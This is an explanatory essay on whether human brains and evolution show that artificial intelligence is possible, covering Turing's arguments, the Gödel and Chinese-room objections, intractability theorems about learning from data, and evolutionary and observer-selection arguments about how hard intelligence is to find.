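# What natural intelligence shows about building artificial intelligence: proof of feasibility and source of design ideas

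## What does it mean to use natural minds as a proof and as a blueprint?

Artificial intelligence (AI) is the field that tries to make machines do things that take thought when people do them. People and other animals already do such things with brains that evolution produced. Since the 1940s, researchers have drawn two kinds of conclusion from this: that intelligent machines can exist, and that brains, genomes and the history of life offer hints about how to build them.

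Using the brain as an existence proof means treating it as an actual case that shows something is possible. A gardener who sees ripe tomatoes on a neighbour's plot in the far north knows that tomatoes can ripen at that latitude, even if she doesn't know the variety or the soil. Using nature as a blueprint means looking to it for design information, as a tailor unpicks an old coat to trace its pieces because he wants the pattern. Knowing that something is possible doesn't always reveal how to do it, since the neighbour may keep her method to herself. Copying a design can also reproduce features that the new one doesn't need. The tailor may copy a seam that was there only because the old cloth came in narrow widths, and an aircraft designer could waste years on flapping wings.

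People today use natural minds both as a proof and as a blueprint. Demis Hassabis, who heads the AI company Google DeepMind, calls the brain the only known existence proof of general intelligence. *Why AI Still Cannot Match the Human Brain*, in MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East, reports that he also told a summit in New Delhi that AI borrows heavily from neuroscience and still lags far behind the brain in efficiency.

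### A product, a process and a record

"Nature" in these arguments can mean the brain, the natural selection that produced it, or the traces of its evolution in fossils, genomes and living species. An argument that holds for one may fail for another.

The brain's signalling cells are neurons, which take in signals from other cells and, when enough arrive together, fire a brief electrical pulse down a long fibre. The signal reaches the next cell across a synapse, a junction whose strength can change with use. Most papers say the human brain has 86 billion neurons. *Eighty-six billion and counting* (Goriely, 2024) traced that number to the brains of four men and calculated that so small a sample supports an average anywhere between 73 and 99 billion. Another laboratory used the same method on the brains of five elderly women, and its counts put the average between 61 and 73 billion. Nobody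 has explained the gap, though few arguments about AI depend on a difference of that size. About 16 billion of the neurons are in the cerebral cortex, the folded outer layer, according to the review *The uniqueness of the human brain*.

Synapses are far more numerous than neurons. *Unraveling Brain Microcircuits, Dendritic Spines, and Synaptic Processing Using Multiple Complementary Approaches* gives about 100 trillion spines for the human cortex. A spine is a small bump on a neuron's branch where an incoming connection usually lands. The total works out to about 6,000 spines per cortical neuron, although a single pyramidal neuron, the type that carries nearly all the spines, can form about 30,000 synapses. Totals also depend on how synapses are counted. Every synapse belongs to two neurons, so *On human nanoscale synaptome* multiplies the number of neurons by the synapses per neuron and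 halves the result.

*The Natural Science Underlying Big History* estimates that the whole human brain runs on about 400 kilocalories a day, or 20 watts, and that it uses 20 to 25 per cent of the body's energy while making up about 2 per cent of its mass. *Physical principles for scalable neural recording* gives a lower figure of about 15 watts.

Natural selection produced brains. Copying errors alter genes, some of the altered animals leave more young than others, and their versions of the genes spread. No step involves foresight. The existence of brains therefore shows both that matter can form a brain and that a blind search can find one, given enough animals and time. *Five Breakthroughs* reports the prevailing view that this took around 600 million years from the first neurons. Those neurons formed diffuse nets, with no recognisable brain.

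That date is a typical example of how people read the record. Neurons are found in jellyfish and their relatives, and in the bilaterians, which are animals with a left and a right side, such as insects and people. *Early transitions in the evolution of cognition* concludes that both groups almost certainly inherited their neurons from a common ancestor. Sponges have no neurons, and it is unclear whether the neurons of comb jellies share that origin. *In vivo replication of a fully functional nerve net*, a study of the small polyp *Hydra*, dates the split between the jellyfish group and the bilaterians to more than 650 million years ago, which would make neurons rather older than the usual figure. Budd (2015), in *Early animal evolution and the origins of nervous systems*, argues for a younger age, in the late Ediacaran, just before the Cambrian period began about 539 million years ago.

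Budd also warns against inferring nervous systems from fossil tracks. Tracks are the most concrete evidence of how early animals behaved. But surroundings can limit what an animal does, and organisms with no nervous system can behave in fairly complex ways.

A genome is a partial record of ancestry, and it also contains the instructions from which each body grows its brain. *The complete sequence of a human genome* (Telomere-to-Telomere Consortium, 2022) reports a sequence of 3.055 billion base pairs, the "letters" of DNA. At two bits per letter, that is about 6 billion bits, only some of which concern the brain.

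### From neurons to neural networks

An artificial neural network is a computer program that copies the rough structure of a nervous system but almost none of its biology. Each unit receives some numbers, multiplies each by a weight, adds the products and applies a simple rule to the sum, such as replacing a negative sum with zero. The output goes to other units. The weights and a few similar settings are the network's parameters, and they play roughly the role of synapse strengths in a brain.

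Suppose a unit receives the numbers 2 and 3 through weights of 0.5 and −0.2. Its weighted sum is 1 − 0.6, or 0.4. Computing this takes two multiplications and one addition, which is three floating-point operations (FLOP). A FLOP is one arithmetic operation by a computer. The number of FLOP measures how much work a calculation takes, and FLOP per second (FLOP/s) measures how fast a machine works.

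Training adjusts the parameters so that the network does better on examples or tasks. If the right answer in the case above was 0.5, raising the weight of 0.5 to 0.55 would produce it. In practice a training program, not a programmer, sets the weights, making very small changes to all of them at once over a great many examples until the errors shrink.

The method is about as old as the electronic computer. Copeland (2004), in *The Essential Turing*, recounts how Wesley Clark and Belmont Farley ran the first computer simulations of neural networks at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology in 1954. They trained networks of at most 128 artificial neurons to recognise simple patterns. They also found that randomly destroying up to a tenth of the neurons in a trained network did not harm its performance.

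*Artificial Intelligence and Metazoan Nervous Systems* describes the biological neuron as a specialised living cell, built from older machinery for secretion and signalling, and denies that it is a "primitive computational point". The unit in the example above is such a point, so the example's likeness to a brain may be limited.

### Four conclusions of rising strength

People who cite the brain as a proof may be making any of four claims, which are easy to confuse. Each claim requires premises that the weaker ones don't.

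The weakest claim is that a thinking machine is physically possible. It assumes that people think and that they do so by physical means, without an immortal soul. If so, some arrangement of matter already thinks, and another could too. But the claim is so weak that a laboratory-grown human being would satisfy it. The British mathematician Alan Turing faced this problem in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (1950), when he had to define "machine". He observed that engineers might one day rear a complete person from a single skin cell. He thought this would deserve the highest praise as biology, but that no one would want to call it "constructing a thinking machine", so he counted only digital computers as machines.

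The claim that a digital computer could think goes further, and the existence of brains does not settle it. A digital computer moves from one definite state to the next under stored instructions. Turing relied on universality, his term for the ability of one digital computer, given enough storage and speed, to mimic any machine that works this way. The argument also assumes that the brain, or whatever in it matters for thought, is close enough to such a machine. Turing conceded that the nervous system is not strictly one, but he pointed to the differential analyser, a calculating machine that works with continuously varying quantities. A digital computer could not predict the analyser's exact answers. But if asked for the value of π, it could choose at random among 3.12, 3.13, 3.14, 3.15 and 3.16, with 3.14 the likeliest, and a questioner would have great trouble telling the two machines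 apart. The example is persuasive for calculators, but it extends to brains only if thought also survives small errors. Universality by itself also sets no limit on the storage or time the mimicry would need.

A further claim is that human engineers can find the design. A suitable program might exist among all possible strings of digits without anyone ever writing it, so this claim needs a premise about search. Natural selection can serve as evidence for that premise, and the roboticist Hans Moravec used it this way when he argued that engineers should be able to repeat its success. But natural selection took hundreds of millions of years of animals living and dying, and engineers need foresight, quicker trials, or a working brain to learn from to make up for that. Using nature as a blueprint therefore supports using it as a proof, because every sound design hint shortens the search.

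The strongest claim is that engineers can find the design soon. Supporting it requires estimates of how much work remains and how fast it can be done, and a person who grants everything else may still expect the work to take a thousand years. Turing cited estimates of the brain's storage that ran from 10 billion to a million billion binary digits. He inclined to the low end, and thought that a billion would be enough for his imitation game, in which a questioner exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine and tries to tell which is which. Parts of the computers of 1950 already worked about a thousand times faster than nerve cells, and Turing thought that the main remaining task was programming. He wrote about a thousand digits of program a day, so sixty people working steadily for fifty years could produce roughly a billion if they threw nothing away. He forecast that in about fifty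 years an average questioner would have no more than a 70 per cent chance of identifying the machine correctly after five minutes. This argument rests on guesses about how much of a brain the task requires, and little of it follows from the fact that brains exist.

### Turing's arguments of 1948 and 1950

Turing had first described both uses two years earlier, in a report for the National Physical Laboratory called "Intelligent Machinery". According to Copeland, the laboratory's director, Sir Charles Darwin, a grandson of the naturalist, dismissed it as a "schoolboy's essay". Turing never published it.

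In Turing's report, the "great positive reason" for believing in thinking machinery is that engineers can imitate any small part of a man. Microphones imitate the ear, television cameras imitate the eye, and remote-controlled robots can balance on their limbs. This leaves a gap in the proof, because nobody doubted that machines could imitate ears and eyes. Turing filled it by arguing that electronic circuits seem to have the essential properties of nerves, since they too can carry information from place to place and store it. A sceptic could reply that nerves have other essential properties.

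He saw little point in copying nerves, although he wrote that engineers could build fairly accurate electrical models of them. He compared the effort to developing cars that walk on legs instead of using wheels. Nerves are compact and durable and use very little energy. The only advantage of circuits was speed, but he thought it might outweigh the rest. He also did not want to copy the whole man. A machine with cameras, wheels and an electronic brain would have to roam the countryside to learn for itself, at some danger to the public. He thought this was probably the "sure" way to a thinking machine, but too slow and impractical. He preferred to build a brain with hardly any body, which could start on chess, cryptography or mathematics.

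Turing did take from nature the way a brain acquires its abilities. Some circuits, such as those for breathing and sneezing, are fixed. The more intellectual activities vary too much to depend on fixed circuits; French and English speakers differ because their brains have had different training. Turing inferred that an infant's cortex is an "unorganised machine", largely random at the start, which training can organise.

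Turing sketched such machines on paper. In one type, every unit has two inputs and gives 0 only when both are 1. A small device on each connection either swaps 0 and 1 as the signal passes or blocks the signal by always giving 1. Pulses from outside switch these devices between settings, so a trainer can cut some connections and open others until the network does a particular job. Turing asserted that, with enough units, these networks could do any job required. Copeland points out that this is false, because no such network can compute "one or the other but not both", and that letting the open devices pass signals unchanged fixes the problem. As far as Copeland knows, Turing was the first to think of building computers from trainable networks of randomly connected, neuron-like parts.

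Turing also liked this picture because a random network should need fewer genes than a breathing centre. He thought it would be wrong to infer that intelligent species evolve easily. A wolf that acquired a human cortex by mutation would gain little, because no one would train it. The mutation might help only among wolves that could already speak. He called all this "rather speculative", but it separates the difficulty of producing a brain from the advantage of having one, which later arguments often merge.

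In 1950 Turing changed the blueprint from the adult mind to the process that produces it. He estimated that sixty programmers might take fifty years to write an adult mind, which seemed slow to him, so he proposed writing a child's mind and educating it. He hoped that a child's brain resembles a new notebook, with "rather little mechanism, and lots of blank sheets". He did not expect anyone to find a good child machine at the first attempt, so an experimenter would have to build one, try to teach it, and then see whether another learned better. In his comparison with evolution, the structure of the child machine corresponds to hereditary material, changes in it to mutation, and the experimenter's judgment to natural selection.

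Turing expected an experimenter to be faster than evolution. Survival of the fittest is a slow way to measure an advantage, and evolution depends on random mutations, whereas a person who traces a weakness to its cause can probably think of a change that will fix it. He still saw a use for randomness in learning, which is a search for behaviour that satisfies the teacher. When many behaviours would do so, trying possibilities at random may work better than going through them in order.

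Turing built one child machine and taught it a few things, but he called his teaching method too unorthodox for the experiment to count as a success. He was more guarded about the proof than he had been in 1948. He returned to the idea that machinery can replace a man part by part, this time comparing the mind to an onion. If we strip away each function of the mind that has a mechanical explanation, perhaps nothing remains at the centre. He classed this argument among "recitations tending to produce belief" and wrote that the only really satisfactory support would come from waiting until the end of the century and then playing the imitation game.

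## Do human minds show that machine minds are possible?

Turing thought that only a working machine would really settle whether machines can think. Others hold that people settled it long ago. The evolutionary psychologist John Tooby (2023), in *The Iron Law Of Intelligence*, writes that we know thinking machines are possible because "they have been overrunning the landscape for millenia". He counts people as machines, which is part of what the sceptics dispute, and an engineer needs more than that anyway. In full, the argument has three premises:

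1. Human brains are physical systems.
2. They produce intelligence by their organisation, meaning the way their parts affect one another, and not by some special property of living tissue.
3. Engineers can reproduce that organisation, or another that does the same work, in a different material.

If all three premises are true, engineers can build an intelligent machine. The existence of people supports the first well, the second partly and the third hardly at all.

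The evidence that the mind is physical is that thought depends closely on the brain. A stroke can remove a person's speech and leave the rest of her thinking intact, and a general anaesthetic stops thought altogether. A believer in souls can answer that the soul uses the brain as a pianist uses a piano, so damage to the brain would disrupt thought even if the soul were unharmed. But the soul would then have to make neurons fire, and neuroscientists have found no neurons that fire without a physical cause.

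The second premise draws some support from the fact that a neuron replaces most of its proteins within weeks, while memories last for decades. The particular molecules evidently don't matter, but the kind of molecule still might, since the cell replaces each protein with another of the same type. *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science* (van Rooij, Guest and colleagues, 2024) gives an example that goes further. Many different procedures can sort a list, and a brain, a computer, a set of water pipes or a crowd of people can carry them out. If thinking is like sorting in this respect, the material is irrelevant, but most of the philosophical objections deny that thinking is like sorting.

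### Gödel's theorem

In 1961 the philosopher John Lucas argued that a theorem by the logician Kurt Gödel shows that the mind is not a machine. The theorem concerns formal systems, which are fixed sets of axioms with rules for deriving statements from them. Gödel showed how to write, in any such system that covers basic arithmetic, a sentence that amounts to "this sentence has no proof in this system". If the system never contradicts itself, it cannot prove the sentence, so the sentence is true. *Mind Mechanism and Materialism* (2025), an essay sympathetic to Lucas on the blog Against Professional Philosophy, continues the argument by supposing that a mind is equivalent to some formal system M. M could not prove its own Gödel sentence, but a person can see that the sentence is true, so the person can do something that M can't.

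The weak point in this argument is the claim that a person can see that M's Gödel sentence is true. The sentence is true only if M is consistent, so a person who doesn't know that M is consistent can't know that the sentence is true. Anyone can prove that *if* M is consistent, its Gödel sentence is true, but M can prove that too. The philosopher Hilary Putnam had already made this reply in 1960. Nobody can inspect the formal system of their own mind, and feeling sure that a system is consistent is weak evidence that it is. Gottlob Frege based arithmetic on axioms that he took for laws of logic, but in 1902 Bertrand Russell wrote to him with a contradiction that followed from them. There may also be true sentences that a particular person can't consistently assert, just as M can't prove its Gödel sentence. C. H. Whiteley's example was "Lucas cannot consistently assert this sentence", which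 everyone except Lucas can assert. Turing had given a shorter answer in 1950: Gödel's result limits every particular machine, but no one has proved that human minds escape such limits.

The physicist Roger Penrose revived the argument in 1989 and concluded that the brain must use some physical process that no digital computer can calculate. The computer scientist Michael Guerzhoy points out in *Taxonomizing Arguments for Language Model Skepticism* (2026) that Penrose still allows that thinking may be computation of another kind, so Penrose's theory doesn't challenge the first premise. If he is right, a machine that used the same process could think too, but a digital computer could not. However, nobody has found evidence that thought depends on such a process.

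### Intelligent behaviour and conscious experience

John Searle, the best-known philosophical critic of AI, also accepted the first premise. Rapaport (2023), in *Is Artificial General Intelligence Impossible?*, quotes him as saying that "our bodies with our brains" are machines. But in a 1980 paper, Searle denied that running a program is enough for having a mind. He imagined himself in a locked room with an English rule book for answering Chinese questions in Chinese characters. The people outside receive perfect replies, although Searle doesn't understand a word. He argued that a computer following the same rules would understand no more than he does, and added that a simulated storm doesn't make anyone wet.

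Searle stipulates that the Chinese room answers every question correctly, so his story can't show that a program will fail at any task. The comparison with a simulated storm is also weaker than it looks. Rapaport holds that emulating a process that deals only in information may amount to carrying it out. Arithmetic supports his view, since a simulated adding machine produces a real sum even though a simulated storm doesn't make the floor wet.

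The neuroscientist Anil Seth separates intelligence from consciousness. In *Conscious Artificial Intelligence and Biological Naturalism* (2025), he challenges the assumption that computation is enough for experience and argues that experience depends on our nature as living organisms. He considers conscious AI unlikely as AI is currently developing, but more plausible if machines become more like brains or living things. If he is right, the second premise is false of consciousness but may still be true of intelligence. Neither his view nor Searle's is an objection to intelligent machines unless someone can identify a task that only a conscious being can do. Programs can now do some of the tasks that were obvious candidates in 1980, such as holding a long conversation.

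### Systems that nobody can predict

Jobst Landgrebe and Barry Smith dispute the third premise in their book *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World*, which concerns artificial general intelligence (AGI), a single system that can do most or all of what people do with their minds. As Rapaport presents their argument, engineers could achieve AGI only by writing software that emulates the human brain, and for that they would need a mathematical model that predicts what the brain will do. But the brain is a complex system, in which averages lose essential information and the next event depends on a long history. They argue that no mathematics can predict such systems well enough, so AGI is impossible in the way that a perpetual motion machine is.

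Rapaport, who has worked on AI for decades, answers that Landgrebe and Smith have described a difficulty and called it an impossibility. They compare their result to Turing's proof that no program can decide, for every program, whether that program will ever stop. Turing derived a contradiction from the assumption that such a program exists, but Landgrebe and Smith have no derivation of that kind. They write of "existing" mathematics and "known" models, and they expect mathematicians to discover new ones. They rely on the opinions of two physicists, Richard Feynman and Werner Heisenberg, to rule out a discovery large enough to matter.

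He also denies that AGI requires an exact model of anything. People drive cars with only a partial picture of the world, and they sometimes miss puns. A machine needs only to come within the range of human ability. Predicting a system exactly is different from building another like it, and the book's examples of complex systems include steam engines and computers, which engineers routinely build. Rapaport compares the argument to a proof that no ladder can reach the moon. Such a proof doesn't show that a rocket will work, and he offers no proof that AGI is achievable.

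Landgrebe and Smith wrote in their book that nobody could even begin to collect the data for training a neural network to reply suitably to any conversation taken as a whole. Rapaport thought in 2023 that ChatGPT arguably gave such replies already, though he denied that it understood what it wrote. Later systems reply far better.

Explaining a mind may well be harder than making one. Herzog, Doerig and Sachse (2023), in *Why computational complexity may set impenetrable barriers for epistemic reductionism*, argue that even if everything is physical, complexity could, under certain conditions, make a full physical explanation of higher-level phenomena unattainable. That would hinder anyone who hopes to understand the mind before building one, but it needn't stop an engineer whose training program adjusts billions of parameters that nobody understands. Developers make today's AI this way, and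 the most precise objection to the third premise is directed at this method.

### A theorem against learning from data

Van Rooij and colleagues grant that thinking is computation, but argue that finding the right program by learning from examples of human behaviour is intractable, meaning that no method can do it in a number of steps that grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size. For a problem of size 100, a computer doing a billion steps a second would need a millisecond to run a method that takes *n*³ steps, and about 40 trillion years to run one that takes 2ⁿ steps.

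They imagine an engineer, Dr. Ingenia, who can draw as many examples as needed from a distribution *D*. Each example pairs a situation, coded as *n* binary digits, with something that a person might do in it. From these Ingenia has to find a program *A*, no longer than some fixed limit, such that

Pr[A(s) ∈ Bₛ] ≥ |Bₛ| / |B| + ε(n)

A(s) is what the program does in situation *s*, B is the set of all possible behaviours, and Bₛ contains those a person might show in *s*. The fraction is the success rate of blind guessing. If 50 of 1,000 possible behaviours would be human-like, guessing succeeds 5 per cent of the time, and the program has to beat that rate by the margin ε(n). The margin can be tiny, as long as it shrinks no faster than 1 over some fixed power of *n*, such as 1/n². Ingenia may also fail on most attempts.

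The other conditions also make Ingenia's task easier. The data contain no errors, a suitable program certainly exists, and Ingenia may use any learning method, including ones that nobody has invented. Van Rooij and colleagues reason that if the task is intractable even under these conditions, it can only be harder for real engineers working with text scraped from the internet.

Their proof relies on a puzzle called Perfect-vs-Chance. A source produces strings of *n* digits, each with a one-digit label. Either some short, fast program predicts every label, or no short program does noticeably better than a coin toss, and the puzzle is to find out which. The computer scientist Shuichi Hirahara showed in 2022 that no fast method can solve this puzzle. Suppose someone had a fast method for Ingenia's task. They could feed it the strings as "situations" and the labels as "behaviours", test the resulting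 program on fresh pairs, repeat this many times and keep the best result. If the best program got 600 labels right out of 1,000, a perfect program would almost certainly exist, because otherwise no short program could do much better than 500. If the score stayed near 500, no perfect program would exist. A fast method for Ingenia's task would therefore give a fast way to solve Perfect-vs-Chance, so there is no such method.

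Van Rooij and colleagues conclude that any AI built within the next few decades will be at best a "decoy" of a human mind.

The existence of people does not refute the theorem, because the theorem is about finding a program. Van Rooij and colleagues accept that the program exists and allow that it may run quickly, but they quote the philosopher Jerry Fodor's remark that "possible in principle bakes no bread". Nor does the existence of people show that sampling human behaviour is a way to find the program, since the first human beings were not made that way.

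Still, evolution found the human design somehow. Three of the same researchers had considered this in an earlier paper, *How Intractability Spans the Cognitive and Evolutionary Levels of Explanation* (Rich, Blokpoel and colleagues, 2020). Several theories hold that evolution gave people quick rules of thumb, or specialised mental modules, which keep everyday thinking easy. Rich and colleagues proved that finding a good set of such rules or modules is itself intractable. Mutation and selection do not avoid this problem, because randomised search is subject to the same limits as other computation. The researchers suggest that the world must somehow be "friendly", tending to present tasks that evolution and brains can solve.

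Guerzhoy argues that if producing organisms with human language is intractable, then either an exponentially unlikely event happened on Earth or P = NP. P = NP would mean that whenever a computer can check a solution quickly, it can also find one quickly. Most computer scientists think this is false, and arguments from intractability assume so. Guerzhoy would sooner doubt that assumption than believe in such luck. But he leaves out the possibility that the problem is intractable in general and easy in the case that arose in our world. If our world made the problem easy enough for evolution, it may also make it easy enough for machine learning.

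### Whose behaviour is in the data?

Guerzhoy (2024) also relies on the difference between the general problem and the actual case in his direct reply to the theorem, *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible*. He observes that *D* means two things. In the explanation it is the distribution of human behaviour, but in the proof it can be any distribution that a computer can sample quickly, because the strings and labels of the puzzle may come from anywhere. Human behaviour is much more orderly. Chess players make legal moves, and the scenes that people respond to have the regular structure of natural images. A method might learn from such data and still fail on the puzzle. The proof therefore establishes only that no fast method can learn everything learnable in principle, which computer scientists already believed in the 1980s.

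Guerzhoy tests the proof by replacing human behaviour with ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, which he can do because the proof uses no facts about people. The proof then implies that no one can train a program to classify the photographs, but researchers did so in 2012. The same reasoning would imply that a program cannot learn to tell dark images from bright ones, which is a trivial task. The networks that succeeded on ImageNet had a helpful inductive bias, meaning that their design favoured some solutions before they were trained on any data. Nobody has shown that researchers cannot find a suitable bias for human-like intelligence.

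A defender might say that human behaviour contains the hard cases. With pencil and paper, people can follow almost any procedure, including one that encrypts a message, and no learner can predict the output without the secret key. Guerzhoy replies that people often write down the intermediate steps, which may make learning easier, and that data chosen to leave those steps out pose an unnatural problem. He adds that he hasn't proved that learning human-like intelligence is tractable. It might still be intractable for a reason no one has found yet.

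The theorem's standard is only slightly better than blind guessing. Existing chatbots far exceed it on everyday exchanges, since a random string of letters is almost never something that a person would write. Van Rooij and colleagues expect chatbots to be wrong in exponentially many situations, and tell anyone who finds an AI very human-like that "you are not testing it critically enough". But the formula weights each situation by how often it occurs, so failures in rare situations count for little. A finite test can't refute a theorem about growth with *n*, and can only suggest that the growth hasn't mattered yet.

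*Respect the P v NP Problem* (2026), a post on the blog Computational Complexity, describes a similar pattern across computing, where problems can be intractable in the worst case but manageable in the cases people care about. By June 2026, AI and other advances had brought most of the benefits people expected from P = NP, while cryptographic codes remained unbreakable.

### A floor and not a ceiling

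If the three premises hold, machines can be as intelligent as even the most intelligent person who ever lived, since that person also thought with a brain. The human example doesn't set an upper limit. Treating the human level as the maximum would require some reason to think that evolution stopped there because nothing better was possible, but many of the known limits on brains exist because brains are part of an animal.

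Machines can exceed the human brain's limits on size, speed and power. A baby's head has to fit through its mother's pelvis, and the adult brain has to fit into about 1,350 cubic centimetres and run on about 20 watts, which the body must get from food. A fast nerve fibre carries signals at around 100 metres per second, so they take 1.5 milliseconds to cross 15 centimetres of brain. Light in a glass fibre travels 300 kilometres in that time, so a machine could be that long and still send a signal from end to end as quickly as a brain sends one from side to side. Neurons rarely fire more than a few hundred times a second, while a computer chip runs through billions of cycles. A data centre that draws one gigawatt uses as much power as 50 million brains.

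None of these ratios measures intelligence. Machines can need far more energy than brains for the same work, and a larger system may not think proportionally better. Speed has a clearer benefit. A machine that reasoned exactly like a good engineer, but ten times as fast, would do a year's thinking in about five weeks, though it would still have to wait for physical processes such as concrete setting. Rapaport also asks which dimension people mean when they speak of machines more intelligent than humans, since the best musician, politician and judge are usually three different people. Gödel's theorem and the intractability results apply to computers of any size.

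### What machines have settled directly

Some abilities no longer need an argument from human brains, because machines have already shown them. On 6 October 2026, the AI company OpenAI released an AI proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, as the complexity theorist Scott Aaronson reported in *The Mathocalypse* (October 2026). The conjecture implies that for many optimisation problems, even a slight improvement on the standard approximate methods is NP-hard, and so intractable unless P = NP. Aaronson also reported that the release included a version for Lean, a program that checks proofs mechanically, and that Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked on the conjecture for years, said the proof contains a completely new construction. An AI proof of the Riemann hypothesis, which describes how the prime numbers thin out, followed in November. Mathematicians had been trying to prove it since 1859.

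Like the brain, each proof is an existence proof, but it is more useful to an engineer because it doesn't depend on the second or third premise. Digital computers produced these proofs, so mathematical research at the highest level doesn't require living tissue or a physical process that computers can't calculate. Lucas's argument now holds only in the narrow sense that a machine equivalent to a consistent formal system can't prove its own Gödel sentence. Lucas claimed that machines would lack mathematical insight, but they now have enough of it to answer questions that people had failed to answer for generations.

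The theorem of van Rooij and colleagues is harder to test this way because it concerns imitating people, and a machine that proves what no mathematician could is not behaving like a person. Developers also train models by rewarding correct answers, whereas Ingenia has only examples of what people do. The two proofs therefore show that engineers can reach some of the highest human abilities without solving Ingenia's problem, but not whether anyone can solve it.

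They also leave Searle's question unanswered. *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?*, a post on Daily Nous, a news site for philosophers, drew comments on an article that argues AGI has already arrived. Patrick Lin objected that the case seemed to depend on behaviourism, the view that having a mind means behaving in suitable ways. Ali Hasan noted that Searle's argument conflicts with the article's claim that a system has a model of the world if it can predict what would happen in different circumstances. Both objections are relevant to whether the machine understands its proof, but they don't cast doubt on the proof.

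For other abilities, people remain the only working example. A child learns to speak from far fewer words than a language model reads, with a brain that uses about as much power as a dim light bulb. The same child learns to climb stairs, peel an orange and tell when her father is joking, and she keeps learning for decades. Van Rooij and colleagues describe a chess player who works out why his opponent has angrily left the room, and later uses the scene in a novel. Language models can now attempt all of that in text. No one has yet shown a machine that combines this range with the skills of a plumber, who can find a leak behind a boiler by feel in an unfamiliar house and improves with experience. The argument for such a machine still needs all three premises, and the third now has to cover bodies as well as brains. Even if a machine proved the Riemann hypothesis, that would not show that engineers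 can match the roughly 17,000 touch receptors in the skin of a human palm and fingers.

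## Does evolution's success show that intelligence is easy to find?

A machine mind may be possible but too hard for anyone to design. Natural selection produced at least one design for a mind without foresight, and since the 1970s several writers have argued that engineers should therefore be able to find one by searching deliberately.

Moravec (1976), in *Today's Computers, Intelligent Machines and Our Future*, based the argument on the fact that the number of ways to put parts together rises exponentially with the number of parts. This means nobody can find a large design by trying every arrangement. Finding small assemblies and joining them into larger ones is much quicker. Evolution did this with proteins, cells and organs, and engineers do the same. Moravec concluded that if our technology can't build some device, we shouldn't expect to find it in nature either, and that designing the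 equal of anything in nature is "not an impossibly difficult task". This is too strong as a general rule, because living cells were common in nature in 1976 but nobody could build one from raw chemicals.

Moravec also pointed out that intelligence had evolved separately in octopuses and in birds. He compared this to flight, which birds, bats and insects had shown to be possible before people did it. Within a few decades of the first aeroplanes, aircraft far outdid the animals.

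The philosopher David Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, reduced the argument to two premises: evolution produced human-level intelligence, and if evolution produced it, then people can produce AI before long (within centuries). Evolution has no foresight, so people, who have some, ought to be much faster. Among the objections he listed are that evolution may have followed a history too complex for anyone to duplicate, or may have needed enormous luck. He then added the words "mechanically and nonmiraculously" to both premises, so that anyone who suspects extraordinary luck has to reject the first one. This clarifies the disagreement but doesn't show that evolution wasn't lucky.

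### Two arguments that share a premise

Shulman and Bostrom (2012), in *How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?*, asked how anyone could tell. They began by separating two arguments that earlier writers had run together. The argument from problem difficulty treats evolution's success as a sign that the problem isn't too hard in general:

1. Evolution produced human intelligence.
2. If evolution produced human intelligence, then producing it is "non-hard" for evolutionary processes.
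3. If it is non-hard for evolutionary processes, then it is not extremely difficult for engineers.
4. If it is not extremely difficult for engineers, they will probably do it before too long.

The argument from evolutionary algorithms is about one particular method. An evolutionary algorithm is a program that makes altered copies of candidate designs, tests them and keeps the better ones. The premises are:

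1. Evolution produced human intelligence.
2. If evolution produced human intelligence, then producing it is "non-hard" for evolutionary processes.
3. Before long, people will have computers fast enough to apply as much selection as our ancestors underwent, and to do so on a human timescale.

Shulman and Bostrom estimated that a straightforward re-run of evolution would remain infeasible even after another century of hardware progress at the usual rate. The argument from algorithms therefore depends on shortcuts, and nobody knew how much computation these would save. Shulman and Bostrom found the argument from problem difficulty more promising.

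That argument has a weakness in the step from evolution to engineers. It needs some confidence in engineers that comes from somewhere other than evolution. But a person with enough of that confidence wouldn't need the argument, because she would expect engineers to solve even problems that are extremely hard for evolution. Shulman's lecture slides, *What can evolution tell us about the feasibility of artificial intelligence?*, provide some evidence for such confidence, listing fire, supersonic flight and nuclear fission as things that came more easily to people than to evolution. Shulman treats evolution's success as an upper bound on a problem's difficulty. The bound is only useful if it is reasonably low, which depends on whether evolution found intelligence by ordinary means or by a fluke.

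### Every observer comes from a success

Bats find their way by echolocation, making sounds and listening for the echoes. If echolocation were extremely hard to evolve, we would probably live on a planet without it, so its presence here is evidence that it isn't. The same reasoning fails for intelligence, because a planet where intelligence never evolved has nobody on it to notice. This is an observation selection effect, a bias in evidence that arises because only some situations contain anyone to observe them. *Observer selection effects*, a handout from Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, lists some of the coincidences that our existence may depend on, such as an unusually stable star and a moon that steadies the planet, and every other intelligent species would have a similar list.

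Suppose, for example, that a billion planets have life and that all civilisations are the same size. Under the Non-hard hypothesis, intelligence evolves on one in ten of these planets, which makes 100 million civilisations. Under the Hard hypothesis, it evolves on one in 100 million, which makes ten. (Shulman and Bostrom's version of Hard uses 1 in 10¹⁰⁰⁰.) Suppose also that we consider the two hypotheses equally likely before we take our own existence into account.

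Earth is not a random pick from all planets with life, because only planets that produced intelligence contain anyone who can ask how easily it evolves. An engineer who overlooks this will reason that Earth had a 10 per cent chance of producing intelligence if Non-hard is true and a 0.000001 per cent chance if Hard is true, and will conclude that Non-hard is ten million times as likely.

The Self-Sampling Assumption accounts for this. Under it, you reason as if you were a random member of your reference class, which is the set of observers you count yourself among. If that class is all evolved intelligent beings, then 100 per cent of its members live on a planet where intelligence evolved, whether Non-hard or Hard is true. Our observation is therefore equally likely under both hypotheses, and the odds stay at one to one.

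Under the Self-Indication Assumption, your own existence also favours hypotheses on which more observers exist. The usual form multiplies each hypothesis's probability by the number of observers who couldn't tell their situation from yours. Non-hard has ten million times as many civilisations, so its odds rise by a factor of ten million, as the engineer concluded.

The neutral result under self-sampling holds only if the universe is large enough. With a thousand living planets instead of a billion, Hard would leave the universe without intelligent life 99,999 times in 100,000, and our existence would be strong evidence against it. Odds of 1 in 10¹⁰⁰⁰ are compatible with our existence only if the universe is vastly larger than the part we can see, as it is in theories that make space infinite. In such a universe, exponentially unlikely events do happen somewhere. Guerzhoy thought it implausible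 that human language arose by luck on that scale, but people who owed their language to such luck would be in the same position as he is.

### The trouble with both assumptions

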